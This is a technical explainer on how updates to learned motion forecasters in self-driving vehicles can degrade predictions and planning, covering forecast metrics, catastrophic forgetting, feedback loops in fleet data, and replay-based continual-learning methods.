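# Updating learned motion forecasters in self-driving vehicles: how updates can harm predictions and planning, and how they are tested and assured

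## What a motion forecaster does and why it is updated

A motion forecaster is the part of a self-driving vehicle's software that estimates where nearby road users will be over the next few seconds. Developers train it on recordings of real traffic, and the vehicle uses its estimates to plan a path. Traffic varies from city to city and changes over time, so developers keep training new versions on new recordings. A new version can score better on average and still do worse in situations that the old one handled, so anyone who releases or assesses an update needs to know what got worse as well as what improved.

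### From perception to control

A self-driving vehicle is travelling in the right-hand lane of a motorway at about 25 metres per second. Slightly ahead, a car is nearing the end of the ramp to the vehicle's right. The car will either speed up and merge in front of the vehicle or slow down and merge behind it.

Many practical systems deal with that car in stages. *Closing the Loop* (Bouzidi, Schlauch and colleagues, 2025) calls this arrangement modular. Perception software turns the sensor data into a list of objects, each with a position, a speed and a heading. The forecaster uses that list to estimate where the car on the ramp will go. The planner rejects paths for its own vehicle that would lead to a collision with that car and chooses one that is safe and comfortable, perhaps by slowing down to open a gap. A controller then converts the chosen path into steering, throttle and braking.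 The cycle repeats with new measurements, so the vehicle keeps revising its forecast until the car has merged. Waymo (2024), which operates robotaxis in the United States, describes its own software as perceiving, predicting and planning, in that order.

An agent is a road user whose motion the forecaster estimates. For the car on the ramp, the inputs are its recent track, the tracks of the agents around it, and a map of the lanes, often with traffic lights and speed limits. *Argoverse 2* (Wilson, Qi and colleagues, 2023) presents a widely used public dataset of 250,000 scenarios from six American cities. Each scenario provides five seconds of tracks, sampled ten times a second, and the task is to forecast the next six seconds.

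The output is normally several paths, each with a probability. In their survey *Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving*, Abdel Madjid, Ahmad and colleagues (2025) explain that this is because the same past can lead to different futures. A forecaster limited to one path might average "joins in front" and "joins behind" and predict that the car will end up alongside the vehicle, which is the least likely outcome.

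Merging complicates forecasting because the merging car's choice depends on what its neighbours do. A forecaster that treats agents one at a time can output two paths that are each plausible but cannot both happen, such as the merging car taking a gap while the car behind closes it. For this reason, Ettinger, Cheng and colleagues (2021) argue that merges, lane changes and unprotected turns call for joint forecasts of the interacting agents. Their paper, *Large Scale Interactive Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Driving*, introduced the Waymo Open Motion Dataset.

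Training examples are easy to obtain by the standards of machine learning, because nobody has to label them by hand. Six seconds after the forecast, the vehicle has usually seen what the other car did, and that observed path is the correct answer. Wilson and colleagues call this self-labelling. The labels include any tracking errors, but every day of driving yields new examples for an update.

### How to score a forecast

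The standard scores are distances in metres between forecast and actual positions. The average displacement error (ADE) is the mean distance over all the forecast time steps, and the final displacement error (FDE) is the distance at the last one. When a forecaster outputs *K* paths, minADE and minFDE score only the best of them. For one agent, with actual position *s* and forecast position *ŝ* of path *k* at step *t*:

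$$\text{minADE}=\min_{k}\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert \hat{s}^{\,k}_{t}-s_{t}\rVert,\qquad \text{minFDE}=\min_{k}\lVert \hat{s}^{\,k}_{T}-s_{T}\rVert$$

A case is a miss if none of the *K* predicted endpoints is within a set distance of the real one. In Argoverse 2 this distance is 2 metres. The miss rate is the share of cases that are misses.

Suppose the car on the ramp in fact drops back and joins behind the vehicle. The forecaster had output three paths, with these invented errors at two, four and six seconds:

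| Forecast path | Probability | Errors (m) | ADE (m) | FDE (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joins in front | 0.6 | 2, 8, 20 | 10.0 | 20.0 |
| Eases off, joins behind | 0.3 | 1, 2, 3 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Brakes hard, joins behind | 0.1 | 3, 4.5, 1.5 | 3.0 | 1.5 |

Here minADE is 2.0 metres, minFDE is 1.5 metres, and the case is not a miss. All three scores look good, although the forecaster gave most of its probability to a path that ended 20 metres from the true endpoint. If only the most probable path counted (*K* = 1), the ADE would be 10 metres, the FDE would be 20 metres, and the case would be a miss.

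The gap is large in practice too. On the Argoverse 2 leaderboard of December 2022, the winning entry had a minFDE of 1.36 metres and a miss rate of 0.19 with six paths, but 4.61 metres and 0.60 with one. Ettinger and colleagues showed that minADE keeps improving as a forecaster outputs more paths, regardless of the confidence it assigns to them. Brier-minFDE, a variant used in *UniTraj* (Feng, Bahari and colleagues, 2024), partly remedies this by adding a penalty of (1 − *p*)², where *p* is the probability of the best-matching path. In the example, the score becomes 1.5 + 0.9² = 2.31.

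Metric definitions also differ between benchmarks, which matters to anyone comparing an update with published figures. *RESET* (2023), a paper on forecasts conditioned on another vehicle's path, computes minADE on the path with the closest endpoint. That rule would select the hard-braking path in the table and give 3.0 metres instead of 2.0. Ettinger and colleagues define a miss with separate limits along and across the direction of travel, and both limits vary with the agent's speed and how far ahead the prediction is.

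A single average over all agents also hides the difference between pedestrians and vehicles. With a simple baseline forecaster, Wilson and colleagues measured a minFDE of 1.31 metres for pedestrians and 5.87 metres for vehicles. Pedestrians move slowly, so forecast errors for them are small, but a one-metre error for a person at the kerb can matter more than a five-metre error for a distant car.

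### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

All of these scores come from open-loop tests, which compare outputs with a recording. The forecasts don't affect the recording, in which the other car joined behind. In a closed-loop test, the software drives a simulated vehicle, so its outputs affect what happens next. If the forecaster gives "joins in front" a high probability, the planner may brake. If it does, two seconds later the vehicle is several metres further back than in the recording, and the next forecast starts from a scene that was never recorded.

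Simulated traffic may or may not respond to what the vehicle does. In nuPlan, a simulator built on more than 1,300 hours of real driving, the other agents either replay their recorded motion or follow a simple driver model. Under replay, the car on the ramp still joins behind the vehicle even if the vehicle has opened a gap that any human driver would take. Despite this limitation, Bouzidi and colleagues reasonably chose replay, because it keeps traffic the same while they swap forecasters. They also note that open-loop benchmarks require one forecast per agent and scenario, while a vehicle on the road forecasts continuously. A forecaster that switches between "in front" and "behind" from moment to moment can therefore pass the benchmark and still make the vehicle hesitate. In their experiments, higher open-loop accuracy did not always go with better driving.

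### Why a frozen forecaster ages

Leaving a deployed model unchanged is cautious only while traffic resembles the training data. When traffic differs from that data, researchers call the difference distribution shift. It can come from new cities, rebuilt junctions, unfamiliar kinds of vehicle or different driving customs. Wilson and colleagues note that motorcycles and mopeds are 15 times as frequent in Miami as in Detroit in winter. A forecaster trained on data with few motorcycles has had little chance to learn how they weave between lanes.

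Feng and colleagues measured how well a forecaster trained in one city predicts motion in another. They trained AutoBot, a small forecaster with 1.5 million parameters, on 10,000 samples from a single city, then measured its error (brier-minFDE) in that city and in others. The version trained in Pittsburgh had an error of 2.4 in Pittsburgh, 2.7 in Boston and 3.5 in Singapore. The version trained in Singapore had an error of 2.1 in Singapore and 4.9 in Pittsburgh. The researchers suggest driving on the left in Singapore as an explanation, but it cannot be the only one, because the version trained in Boston had an error of 4.1 in Pittsburgh, and both cities drive on the right.

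When the same team trained a larger forecaster, MTR, on three datasets together, its error on nuScenes, the smallest of the three, fell from 2.86 to 2.27. So a commercial forecaster trained on far more data than AutoBot was would presumably lose less accuracy in a new city. These experiments measure the effect of a change of place and provide little evidence of how fast a forecaster's accuracy declines in a city it was trained on.

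For an operator that wants to expand, though, place is the pressing issue. Waymo's preparation for London shows the practice. In April 2026, Waymo (2026) reported that local specialists had driven its vehicles for tens of thousands of miles there, and that this early mileage had enabled its team to train the driving software in a simulated London. The company says that operating in several cities improves its system because road layouts and driving styles differ, according to Koopman, in *How do you teach a robotaxi London?*

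An operator could avoid some of this risk by driving only where the old forecaster works, but it cannot stop the roads there from changing. Deciding whether to update therefore means weighing the risk that the new version may have lost some of the old one's abilities against the risk of keeping a version that never learned to handle some situations.

### Three kinds of update

Full retraining means training on all the old data together with the new. Kang, Kum and Kim call this joint training in *Continual Learning for Motion Prediction Model via Meta-Representation Learning*, and say it performs decently across all environments. Each update takes more computation than the last, because the developer trains again on all the data the previous version had already seen. The forecaster can also perform badly in rare environments. If a new city supplies one example in a thousand, the forecaster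 will learn mostly from the other 999.

Incremental training starts from the deployed model and trains it further on new data before a release. It takes much less compute than retraining from scratch, and all of the further training can focus on the new city. But it can cause catastrophic forgetting, a large loss of accuracy on earlier data. Continual learning, a branch of machine learning, tries to prevent this loss while still saving compute, often by replay, which mixes some stored old examples into the new ones. *ContinualDrive* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2026) defines a post-deployment update as offline training of the deployed model on newly logged driving. Its benchmark tests planners rather than forecasters, but the release decision has the same form.

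Test-time adaptation changes the model's parameters inside the vehicle while the model is in use. Once the car on the ramp has merged behind the vehicle, the vehicle can compare what happened with its forecast from six seconds earlier and adjust the forecaster before the next ramp. This is the fastest response to unfamiliar traffic, but also the hardest to check. Full retraining and incremental training both produce a fixed model that engineers can test before any passenger rides with it, whereas a vehicle that adapts on the road soon runs a model that nobody has tested.

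### What operators disclose

Waymo and Tesla both described parts of their process in 2025 and 2026. Their descriptions suggest that they train models away from the vehicle before release, but it is unclear whether they retrain fully or incrementally for a release.

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) gives a fuller account. An evaluation system called the Critic flags poor driving in logs from the driverless fleet. Waymo generates better alternatives, trains on them, and tests the improved software in simulation. It deploys the new version only after its safety framework "confirms the absence of unreasonable risk". This process makes it unlikely that vehicles change their own parameters, although Waymo does not explicitly rule it out. Waymo also does not say how much old data it uses, or whether training starts from the deployed model or from scratch. In the conference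 talk *ML at Waymo*, Tsui (2026) listed learning from the latest driving data with less delay as one of the company's challenges, an aim that fits either method.

Tesla discloses less. Tessie's *Version 2026.26.6.5* (2026), a third-party copy of release notes from August 2026, lists an upgrade to the reinforcement learning stage of training, in which a network learns from rewards and penalties. It is unclear from the notes whether Tesla trained the network from scratch or continued from the previous release. Teslarati reported that Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI work, has described a pipeline that selects the most valuable training samples from the fleet's data. According to the newsletter Ride AI, Tesla used an offline pipeline to make a version for older cars by distillation, which means training a smaller model to reproduce a larger one. So when Abdel Madjid and colleagues write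 that Tesla's model "continuously learns" from its fleet, they most likely mean that the cars supply data and the training happens elsewhere. The chip supplier NVIDIA describes a similar cycle for robotaxis in general, which consists of collecting data, training in a data centre, validating in simulation and updating the vehicle.

Distillation also makes it harder to distinguish full retraining from incremental training. Waymo trains large "teacher" models and distils them into "students" small enough to run on a vehicle. A company could train a teacher incrementally for years and still produce each student from scratch. If it said only that it "retrains" its model, readers could not tell where forgetting might occur.

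A second complication is that the forecaster may no longer be a separate model. In a March 2025 survey, Abdel Madjid and colleagues described Waymo's system as modular, with components that engineers test independently. But in December 2025, Waymo said that one decoder both forecasts other road users and generates the vehicle's path, and that training signals pass through the whole model. According to Fortune (2025), Tesla switched in 2024 to a fully end-to-end network, which goes from camera images to driving. In such a network, training that improves the forecast of the merging car can also change how the vehicle responds to it, because the two tasks share parameters. Waymo keeps some structure that engineers can inspect, such as explicit objects and road elements, and a separate layer on the vehicle checks each path the model generates. Most research on updating forecasters, including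 that of Kang and colleagues, still concerns stand-alone models. Its findings about forgetting probably also apply to joint networks, but developers of those networks have to test the driving as well as the forecasts after every update, even one meant to change only the forecasts.

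## How an update makes forecasts worse

A forecaster uses the same parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, for every scene. Training that improves its forecasts at roundabouts in a new city therefore also changes its forecasts for a car on a motorway ramp. Researchers have measured how much accuracy on old data can fall as a result. An update can also do harm in other ways, such as by moving probability from one path to another or by training the forecaster on flawed logs, but the evidence for most of these is indirect.

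### One training step

Training reduces a loss, a number that measures how badly the forecasts fit the recorded paths. For each batch of examples, the training software computes the gradient of the loss, a list with one entry per parameter that gives how fast the loss rises as that parameter increases. It then moves the parameters a little in the opposite direction. If *θ* stands for the parameters, *g*<sub>new</sub> for the gradient on the new data and *η* for the learning rate, which sets the size of the step, then one step is

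$$\theta' = \theta - \eta\, g_{\text{new}}$$

The old data play no part in this step, but the loss on them changes as well. For a small step, the change is roughly the dot product of the old-data gradient and the movement of the parameters:

$$\Delta L_{\text{old}} \approx g_{\text{old}}\cdot(\theta'-\theta) = -\eta\; g_{\text{old}}\cdot g_{\text{new}}$$

A dot product multiplies the matching entries of two vectors and adds the results. If the dot product of the gradients of the old and new losses is positive, the gradients point broadly the same way and the update step lowers both losses. If it is negative, the step raises the old loss.

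If a two-parameter model has a loss gradient of (1, 0) on the old data and (−0.8, 0.6) on the new data, the dot product of the gradients is −0.8. A gradient step on the new data with a learning rate of 0.1 then raises the old loss by about 0.08 and lowers the new loss by about 0.1 × (0.64 + 0.36) = 0.1. If the new gradient were (0.8, 0.6) instead, the step would lower the old loss by about 0.08.

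In traffic, a negative dot product can arise when similar scenes have different outcomes. Suppose a car that slows near the end of a ramp usually still merges in front in the old city, but behind in the new one. Training on the new examples then moves the parameters away from the values that suit the old ones. In *Continual Interactive Behavior Learning With Traffic Divergence Measurement*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2022) call the difference between scenes the main cause of forgetting, but say that forgetting may not happen when the new scene closely resembles an old one.

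A well-trained deployed model sits near the minimum of its loss on the old data, where the average old gradient is close to zero, so the first step on new data barely changes the average loss on the old data. As further steps move the parameters away from that minimum, the old gradient grows and begins to oppose the new one. If the old loss is shaped like a bowl, the damage grows with the square of the distance moved, so a short update with a low learning rate may do little harm, but a long one may do a lot. Even the first step can make some old cases better and others worse, because their gradients cancel out in the average without each being zero.

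In *Escaping Stability-Plasticity Dilemma in Online Continual Learning for Motion Forecasting*, Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025) compared the gradients of randomly chosen stored examples with those of the latest new examples while training a forecaster. Nearly half of the pairs pointed in opposing directions, which shows that individual old and new examples often conflict. But about half would also conflict if the gradients were unrelated, so the result doesn't show that the old data as a whole opposed the new.

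### The table of errors by stage and test set

To measure forgetting, a developer tests the forecaster on every test set after every stage of training. Here is an invented example with three cities and errors (minFDE) in metres:

| Training so far | Test: city A | Test: city B | Test: city C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage 1: city A | 1.0 | 2.4 | 2.9 |
| Stage 2: then city B | 1.3 | 1.1 | 2.6 |
| Stage 3: then city C | 1.6 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

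Each diagonal entry gives the error in a city just after the forecaster has trained on that city. The entries below it give the error in the same city after later training. In city A, the error grew from 1.0 to 1.6 metres.

Backward transfer condenses this into one number. If *R*<sub>r,i</sub> is the error on test set *i* after stage *r*, and there are *N* stages, then

$$\text{BWT}=\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{i=1}^{N-1}\left(R_{N,i}-R_{i,i}\right)$$

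In the example, backward transfer is (0.6 + 0.1) / 2 = 0.35 metres. Because the scores are errors, a positive value means forgetting. In papers that score accuracy, a negative value means forgetting, so a reader has to check which kind of score a published figure uses.

A low value for backward transfer can also be misleading. In *What Is the Influence of Task Order in Continual Learning?*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a forecaster on four kinds of road layout in all 24 possible orders, with four training methods and three repeats of each combination, for a total of 288 runs. The urban-merge dataset was 10 to 25 times smaller than the other three. When the forecaster learned it first, its error on that dataset averaged 21.5 metres immediately afterwards. Training on the other datasets then reduced that error, and backward transfer was −12.2 metres.

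Most of that improvement was recovery from a very poor start. The final error in these runs averaged 1.28 metres over the four datasets, compared with about 1.5 metres in runs that began with another dataset. The study's definition exaggerates the effect because it averages the differences over all later stages instead of using only the last. The first dataset is counted at every stage, so with four datasets its weight is (1 + 1/2 + 1/3) / 3, or 11/18.

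Backward transfer also uses the wrong baseline for a release decision. Suppose the deployed model has an error of 1.0 metre at roundabouts. Training on a new batch of roundabout logs raises it to 1.3 metres, and later stages leave it there. Backward transfer for roundabouts is zero because the error has not changed since that training, even though it is 0.3 metres higher than the deployed model's. In *ContinualDrive*, Li and colleagues saw this with one of their two planners. Its average loss of performance relative to the deployed version was already present just after it learned each group of scenarios. A developer can avoid the problem by adding a row for the deployed model to the table and comparing the last row with it.

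### How much forecasters forget

Feng and colleagues ran a simple test of forgetting in 2024. They trained AutoBot, the small forecaster from their comparison of cities, on 30,000 samples from one dataset. They then fine-tuned it, or trained it further, on another. Finally, they measured the change in brier-minFDE on both:

| First dataset | Fine-tuned on | Gain on the new dataset | Loss on the first dataset |
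|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo Open Motion | Argoverse 2 | 0.92 | 0.52 |
| Argoverse 2 | Waymo Open Motion | 2.06 | 0.98 |

In both directions, the forecaster lost about half as much on the old data as it gained on the new. The researchers attribute this to the large gap between the datasets. Different companies recorded and labelled them, so the gap is probably wider than between two cities in one fleet's logs. The experiment is therefore good evidence that plain fine-tuning causes forgetting, but it is a poor basis for estimating how much a commercial forecaster would forget.

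Lin and colleagues (2025) measured forgetting over a longer sequence. They trained a forecaster on eleven datasets of intersections, roundabouts and merges, one after another, using each example only once. When the forecaster had no protection against forgetting, its miss rate on earlier datasets was on average 20.3 percentage points higher than just after it had learned them, and its endpoint error was about 1.2 metres higher.

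The damage rose and fell over the course of training. Backward transfer in the miss rate reached 45.9 points after the fourth dataset, a motorway merge, so a version released at that point would have been one of the worst in the series. It fell to 25.8 after a roundabout and an intersection, rose to 38.2 after a second dataset from the same motorway site, and ended at 10.1. Each figure averages over more datasets than the one before, which explains some of the changes. Still, the pattern suggests that the damage depends heavily on what the forecaster was trained on last, and that later training on familiar kinds of scene can repair part of it.

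Chance also has a large effect. In the task-order study, Li and colleagues trained each combination of order and method three times. Excluding the first stage, differences between these repeats accounted for 52% of the variation in endpoint error on newly learned data, the order for about 26%, and the training method for 2%. So two updates trained on the same data in the same way can differ considerably, and a single bad run is weak evidence that the new data caused the harm. Larger forecasters with longer training may vary less.

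### Probabilities, confidence and stability

An update can make forecasts worse by changing only the probabilities of the predicted paths. Suppose the car on the ramp joins behind the vehicle, and the deployed model gave this path a probability of 0.6 but the updated model gives it 0.2. Neither minADE nor minFDE changes, but the penalty in brier-minFDE rises from 0.4² = 0.16 to 0.8² = 0.64, an increase of 0.48. An increase of that size in every case would explain nearly all of the 0.52 by which AutoBot's score worsened on the Waymo data. However, Feng and colleagues report only the combined score for this experiment, so the share due to probabilities is unknown.

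Such shifts are likely because a forecaster's learned probabilities reflect how often each outcome occurs in its training data. If 70% of cars on a certain kind of ramp merge in front in the old city and 30% do in the new one, and nothing in the input distinguishes the cities, then training on equal amounts of data from both will push the forecast towards 50%, which is wrong in both cities.

An update can also make a forecaster overconfident. A forecaster is well calibrated if the outcomes it gives a probability of 0.9 happen about 90% of the time. *Uncertainty-Aware Trajectory Prediction via Rule-Regularized Heteroscedastic Deep Classification* (2025) measures calibration with the expected calibration error. This metric groups forecasts into bins by probability and averages the gaps between stated probability and observed frequency, weighting each bin by the number of forecasts in it. If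 a forecaster gives 1,000 forecasts a probability of 0.9 and only 700 turn out right, the gap in that bin is 0.2.

A survey, *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025), concludes that forecasters often underestimate their uncertainty in novel or complex scenes, and that researchers have studied calibration far less than other aspects of uncertainty. *Forecasting the Past* (2026) warns that overconfident errors in unfamiliar scenes could lead to catastrophic failures. Both works are about scenes that are new to the forecaster, but it seems reasonable to infer that forecasters would also be overconfident in scenes they have forgotten. This would be worse than an ordinary loss of accuracy, because the predicted probabilities would not alert the planner that the forecast was unreliable. A developer can check for this by computing the calibration error on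 old test sets before and after an update.

An update can also make forecasts unstable. If the deployed model gives "joins behind" a probability of 0.6 and "joins in front" 0.3, small changes in the car's measured speed will rarely reverse the ranking. If an update moves the probabilities to 0.46 and 0.44, the same small changes may reverse the ranking several times before the car merges. Bouzidi and colleagues offer this as a possible explanation for the fluctuating forecasts of two AutoBot models in their simulations. The fluctuations made one type of planner replan often and drive jerkily.

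*Mode Collapse Happens* (2025) proposes a simple test for this problem. For each pair of interacting agents, the test tracks how the forecaster predicts they will most likely pass each other. One change in this prediction is acceptable, since a forecaster should be able to correct itself, but two or more count as inconsistent. Both studies show that some forecasters are more stable than others, but neither compares successive versions of the same forecaster. It is therefore an inference that an update could make a stable forecaster unstable.

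### Errors and gaps in the logs

Forecasters learn from labels that tracking software generates automatically, so during an update they also learn from the software's mistakes. Suppose two cars are side by side where a ramp joins a motorway, and the tracker swaps their identities. The log will then show a car jumping sideways into the next lane. If this happens often at one junction, the forecaster may learn to expect such jumps there.

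Small tracking errors appear to be tolerable. *PPT* (2024) found that using automatically generated tracks for pretraining, the first phase of training, improved forecasts. The tracks deviated from human annotations by less than 0.5 metres on average. But an average can hide rare, large errors such as swapped identities, and the experiments did not test updates to a deployed model.

Gaps in the logs are probably a bigger problem than noise. Most recorded driving is straight ahead, so ordinary cases dominate the gradient of almost every batch. If 99 examples in a batch share one gradient and the hundredth has a different gradient of the same length, the step raises the loss on the hundredth whenever the cosine of the angle between the two gradients is below about −0.01. A very slight conflict is enough because the hundredth example has so little weight in the batch.

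In the task-order study, the forecaster's error just after learning the urban-merge dataset was 3.30 metres when that dataset came second, 1.87 metres when it came third and 1.18 metres when it came fourth. Errors for the other datasets in those positions were between 0.88 and 1.32 metres. The urban-merge dataset was the smallest and had the most distinctive speeds, and Li and colleagues say that either or both could explain why the forecaster failed on it when it came first. If size is the main reason, an operator that adds a few days of logs from a new city should expect poor results there until it has collected more.

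### When the vehicle's own driving shapes its training data

A fleet's logs record how other people behave around that fleet's vehicles. If those vehicles change how they drive, the people around them will respond differently, and the next forecaster will be trained on those responses. Machine-learning researchers call it performative prediction when deploying a model changes the data it later encounters. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) gives the example of a navigation system that predicts which route will be fastest. Drivers follow its advice, the route fills up, and the prediction is no longer accurate.

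A forecast can help make itself come true, which makes its errors harder to see. Suppose that on a particular motorway ramp, cars join in front of the vehicle 50% of the time if it holds its speed and 90% of the time if it brakes. The first forecaster puts the chance at 60%, slightly too high for a vehicle holding its speed, and the planner brakes whenever the forecast exceeds 55%. The vehicle therefore brakes every time, 90% of cars join in front of it, and the logs record this correctly. A new version trained on these logs forecasts 90%.

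The new version is more accurate than the old one on the fleet's logs. But the planner uses the forecast to decide whether to brake, and that decision depends on what would happen if the vehicle did not brake. The correct forecast for that situation is still 50%, and the logs no longer contain any cases that could show it. A forecaster that takes the vehicle's planned path as an input could distinguish braking from not braking, but only if the training data include both.

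In this example, the vehicle brakes too often. The opposite error could be dangerous. If the forecaster predicts that other cars will yield, the planner may hold the vehicle's speed, and most drivers will then yield because they have little choice. The logged behavior matches the forecast, so the next version predicts yielding with more confidence, and the planner leaves less room for a driver who does not yield.

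*When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) defines a model feedback loop as one in which training or validation data depend on decisions based on a model's earlier predictions. A test set drawn from the same fleet will have the same bias as the training data, so it can't reveal the problem. The paper also describes a sampling feedback loop, in which decisions reduce the data from some groups, which may eventually vanish from the training set. An operator might cause one by routing its vehicles around a junction where they drive badly. Each new version would then have fewer examples from that junction.

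These works describe feedback in machine learning generally, so the claim that it affects motion forecasters is an inference from how fleets collect their data. The effect should be strongest when most logs come from the company's own driverless vehicles, and weaker when they also include plenty of human driving, because human drivers do not act on the forecasts. Occasionally varying how the vehicle drives would also weaken the effect, provided every variant is safe.

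### How an average hides the harm

Many of these problems affect only a small share of cases, and a mean error can easily conceal them. Suppose a developer tests an update on 10,000 cases. In 9,900 of them the error falls by 0.05 metres, and in the other 100 it rises by 2 metres. The mean change is

$$\frac{9{,}900\times(-0.05)+100\times 2}{10{,}000}=-0.0295\ \text{m}$$

The mean error therefore improves by about 3 centimetres. The median improves by 5 centimetres and does not reveal the problem. The mean would get worse only if the 100 cases each worsened by more than 4.95 metres. If those cases all involve cars merging from short ramps, the update has seriously damaged the model's ability to forecast such merges, even though the headline score has improved.

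Comparisons between different forecasters show a similar pattern. Feng and colleagues found that MTR had a lower average error than AutoBot on the Waymo data but did worse on left U-turns (4.58 against 4.32) and on nearly straight paths that drift left (2.90 against 2.69).

Splitting the results by type of manoeuvre will expose a loss concentrated in one category, but not one scattered across several or in a category that nobody thought to define. So the developer also has to compare the two versions case by case. In *ContinualDrive*, Li and colleagues count pass-to-fail cases, which the deployed model passes and the updated one fails. They also cite research on forecasters that uses the term "case-level forgetting" for the loss of individual cases while the averages look stable.

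## Choosing a training method that keeps old skills

An ordinary training step on new data does not use the old data, and methods for preventing forgetting restore some of the old data's influence. A developer can retrain on all the data, mix a small stored sample of old data into the new data, block training steps that would raise the loss on that sample, or use separate parameters for each kind of traffic. The choice depends mostly on which old recordings the developer still has and how long an update may take.

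### Full retraining

Full retraining usually starts from scratch. Batches include old scenes in proportion to their share of the data, so training is unlikely to worsen predictions on many of them at once. Researchers use the result as the standard that methods that need less compute should approach.

Full retraining assumes that the developer still has the old recordings, may still use them, and has labelled everything in them that the new version must forecast. It also takes longer with every update. Schischka, Gosala and colleagues (2026), in *Class-Incremental Motion Forecasting*, measured this growth on a forecaster that works directly from camera images. Three successive rounds of full retraining took 3 hours 17 minutes, 6 hours 41 minutes and 9 hours 59 minutes, a total of just under 20 hours, compared with 12.5 hours for their incremental method. If each new batch of recordings takes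 one unit of time to train on, twenty rounds of full retraining would need 210 units in total, compared with about 20 for the incremental method.

Full retraining can still make a forecaster worse at individual cases it used to predict well, either by chance or because rare hazards contribute so little to the loss. The typical sign is a good average score with poor results in a small city or on a rare manoeuvre. Sampling those examples more often during training helps, but leaves less room in each batch for other examples.

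### Replay and its sampling rules

Replay keeps a limited store of old examples, called a buffer, and adds some of them to every training batch. The training loss becomes

$$L = L_{\text{new}} + \beta\, L_{\text{buffer}}$$

where *β* sets how much the stored examples count. In the earlier two-parameter example, the old gradient was (1, 0) and the new one (−0.8, 0.6). With *β* = 1 the combined gradient is (0.2, 0.6), and a step with a learning rate of 0.1 lowers both losses by about 0.02. Without replay, the same step lowered the new loss by 0.1 and raised the old one by 0.08. Replay therefore protects the old data at the price of slower learning on the new.

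It can only protect what the buffer represents, so the rule for filling the buffer matters. The usual rule is reservoir sampling, which gives every example the same chance of ending up in the buffer, even if nobody knows in advance how long the stream of data will be. A buffer with *M* slots first fills up with the first *M* examples. When the *n*-th example arrives after that, the software stores it with probability *M*/*n* and overwrites a random slot. Any example already in the buffer therefore survives that arrival with probability (*n* − 1)/*n*. For an example that arrived at position *k*, after the buffer was full, the chance of being in the buffer at the end of a stream of *N* examples is

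$$\frac{M}{k}\cdot\frac{k}{k+1}\cdot\frac{k+1}{k+2}\cdots\frac{N-1}{N}=\frac{M}{N}$$

If every example has an equal chance of being kept, the buffer is likely to lose rare hazards. Suppose the buffer has 1,000 slots, the stream contains 50,000 examples, and 20 of those show a car reversing down a motorway ramp. Each example has a 2% chance of being kept, so the buffer will hold 0.4 of the 20 on average, and the chance that it holds none is about 67% (0.98²⁰). The buffer would need about 7,000 slots to have a 95% chance of keeping at least one. If the stream grows to 500,000 examples and no other car reverses down a ramp, the chance that a 1,000-slot buffer holds none of the 20 rises to 96%.

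Gradient-diversity sampling tries to correct this by favouring unusual examples. For each new example, the software computes the gradient of the loss and compares it with the gradients of a few randomly chosen stored examples. The similarity score *q* is the highest cosine among these comparisons plus one, so it runs from 0 (opposite to all of them) to 2 (the same direction as one of them). Once the buffer is full, a new example is eligible only if its score is below 1. The software then picks a stored example as a candidate for removal, with a preference for high scores, and replaces it with probability

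$$\frac{q_{\text{stored}}}{q_{\text{stored}}+q_{\text{new}}}$$

If the new example scores 0.8 and the candidate 1.6, the chance of replacement is two in three.

A car reversing down a ramp would probably produce an unusual gradient and be stored in the buffer. But so would a car that appears to jump sideways because the tracker swapped two identities, so this rule may also collect labelling errors. The scores also go out of date, because they depend on the parameters when each example was stored. Reservoir sampling makes it harder to enter the buffer as the stream gets longer, but this rule doesn't, which gives recent examples an advantage over old ones.

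The simplest way to keep examples of a known hazard is to reserve buffer slots for them, leaving sampling rules to cover hazards that nobody has listed. Reserving slots for all 20 reversing cars would take up only 2% of the buffer.

### How much forgetting replay prevents

Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) describe Dual-LS in *Complementary Learning System Empowers Online Continual Learning of Vehicle Motion Forecasting*. The method stores examples for replay in two buffers, one filled by reservoir sampling and the other by gradient diversity. It also keeps two running averages of the forecaster's parameters, one of which follows recent training more closely. For each replayed example, training pulls the forecaster's output towards the recorded endpoint and towards the output of whichever average is more accurate on that example.

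The team used INTERACTION, a dataset of tracks that drones recorded at intersections, roundabouts and motorway merges in several countries. They trained a forecaster on eight locations in turn, used each example only once, and repeated the sequence ten times. The forecaster used one second of tracks to predict where a vehicle would be three seconds later. In one roundabout case, plain training on later locations led the forecaster to predict that a car would leave at the next exit, but the car stayed in the inner lane. With Dual-LS, the forecast stayed close to what the car actually did.

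Dual-LS reduced forgetting by up to 74.31%, but this is the best case, so a developer should expect less. The paper also claims that Dual-LS reduces "computational resource demand" by up to 94.02% compared with full retraining. This figure is based on the amount of data processed, which Li and colleagues treat as roughly proportional to peak memory, so it doesn't show that an update takes 94% less time.

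*H2C* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025), by an overlapping team, combines the same two kinds of buffer but stores the forecaster's original output with each example instead of maintaining averaged copies. The team compared H2C with DER, which uses reservoir sampling, and GSS, which uses gradient diversity. The table gives backward transfer in endpoint error, in metres, after eight locations. Plain training scored 1.65.

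| Method | Sampling rule | 500 slots | 1,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DER | Reservoir | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| GSS | Gradient diversity | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.32 | 0.19 |
| H2C | Both | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.08 |

Diversity sampling alone did badly with small buffers and well with large ones, and the combined method, H2C, did best at every size. However, the methods also differ in their training targets. DER trains the forecaster to match its own earlier outputs, GSS uses the recorded endpoints, and H2C uses both. Some of H2C's lead may therefore come from its training targets rather than from how it chooses examples.

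The paper reports that H2C "reduces catastrophic forgetting" by 22.71% on average, but this is a difference in miss rate, measured in percentage points. It also gives 5.26 metres as the average reduction in endpoint forgetting, but that is the sum over four sequences of locations, and the average is about 1.3 metres. This is still a large improvement, since endpoint forgetting under plain training was between 0.66 and 1.78 metres.

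Kang and colleagues tested much smaller updates. They pre-trained a forecaster on 400 scenes from nuScenes, a dataset from Boston and Singapore, and then updated it on 50 more scenes, one at a time, with buffers of only 20 to 40 stored examples. During pre-training, their method repeatedly trains the forecaster on a few scenes in sequence and rewards internal features that still work afterwards. During the updates, it adds new examples to the buffer only if their features differ enough from those already stored.

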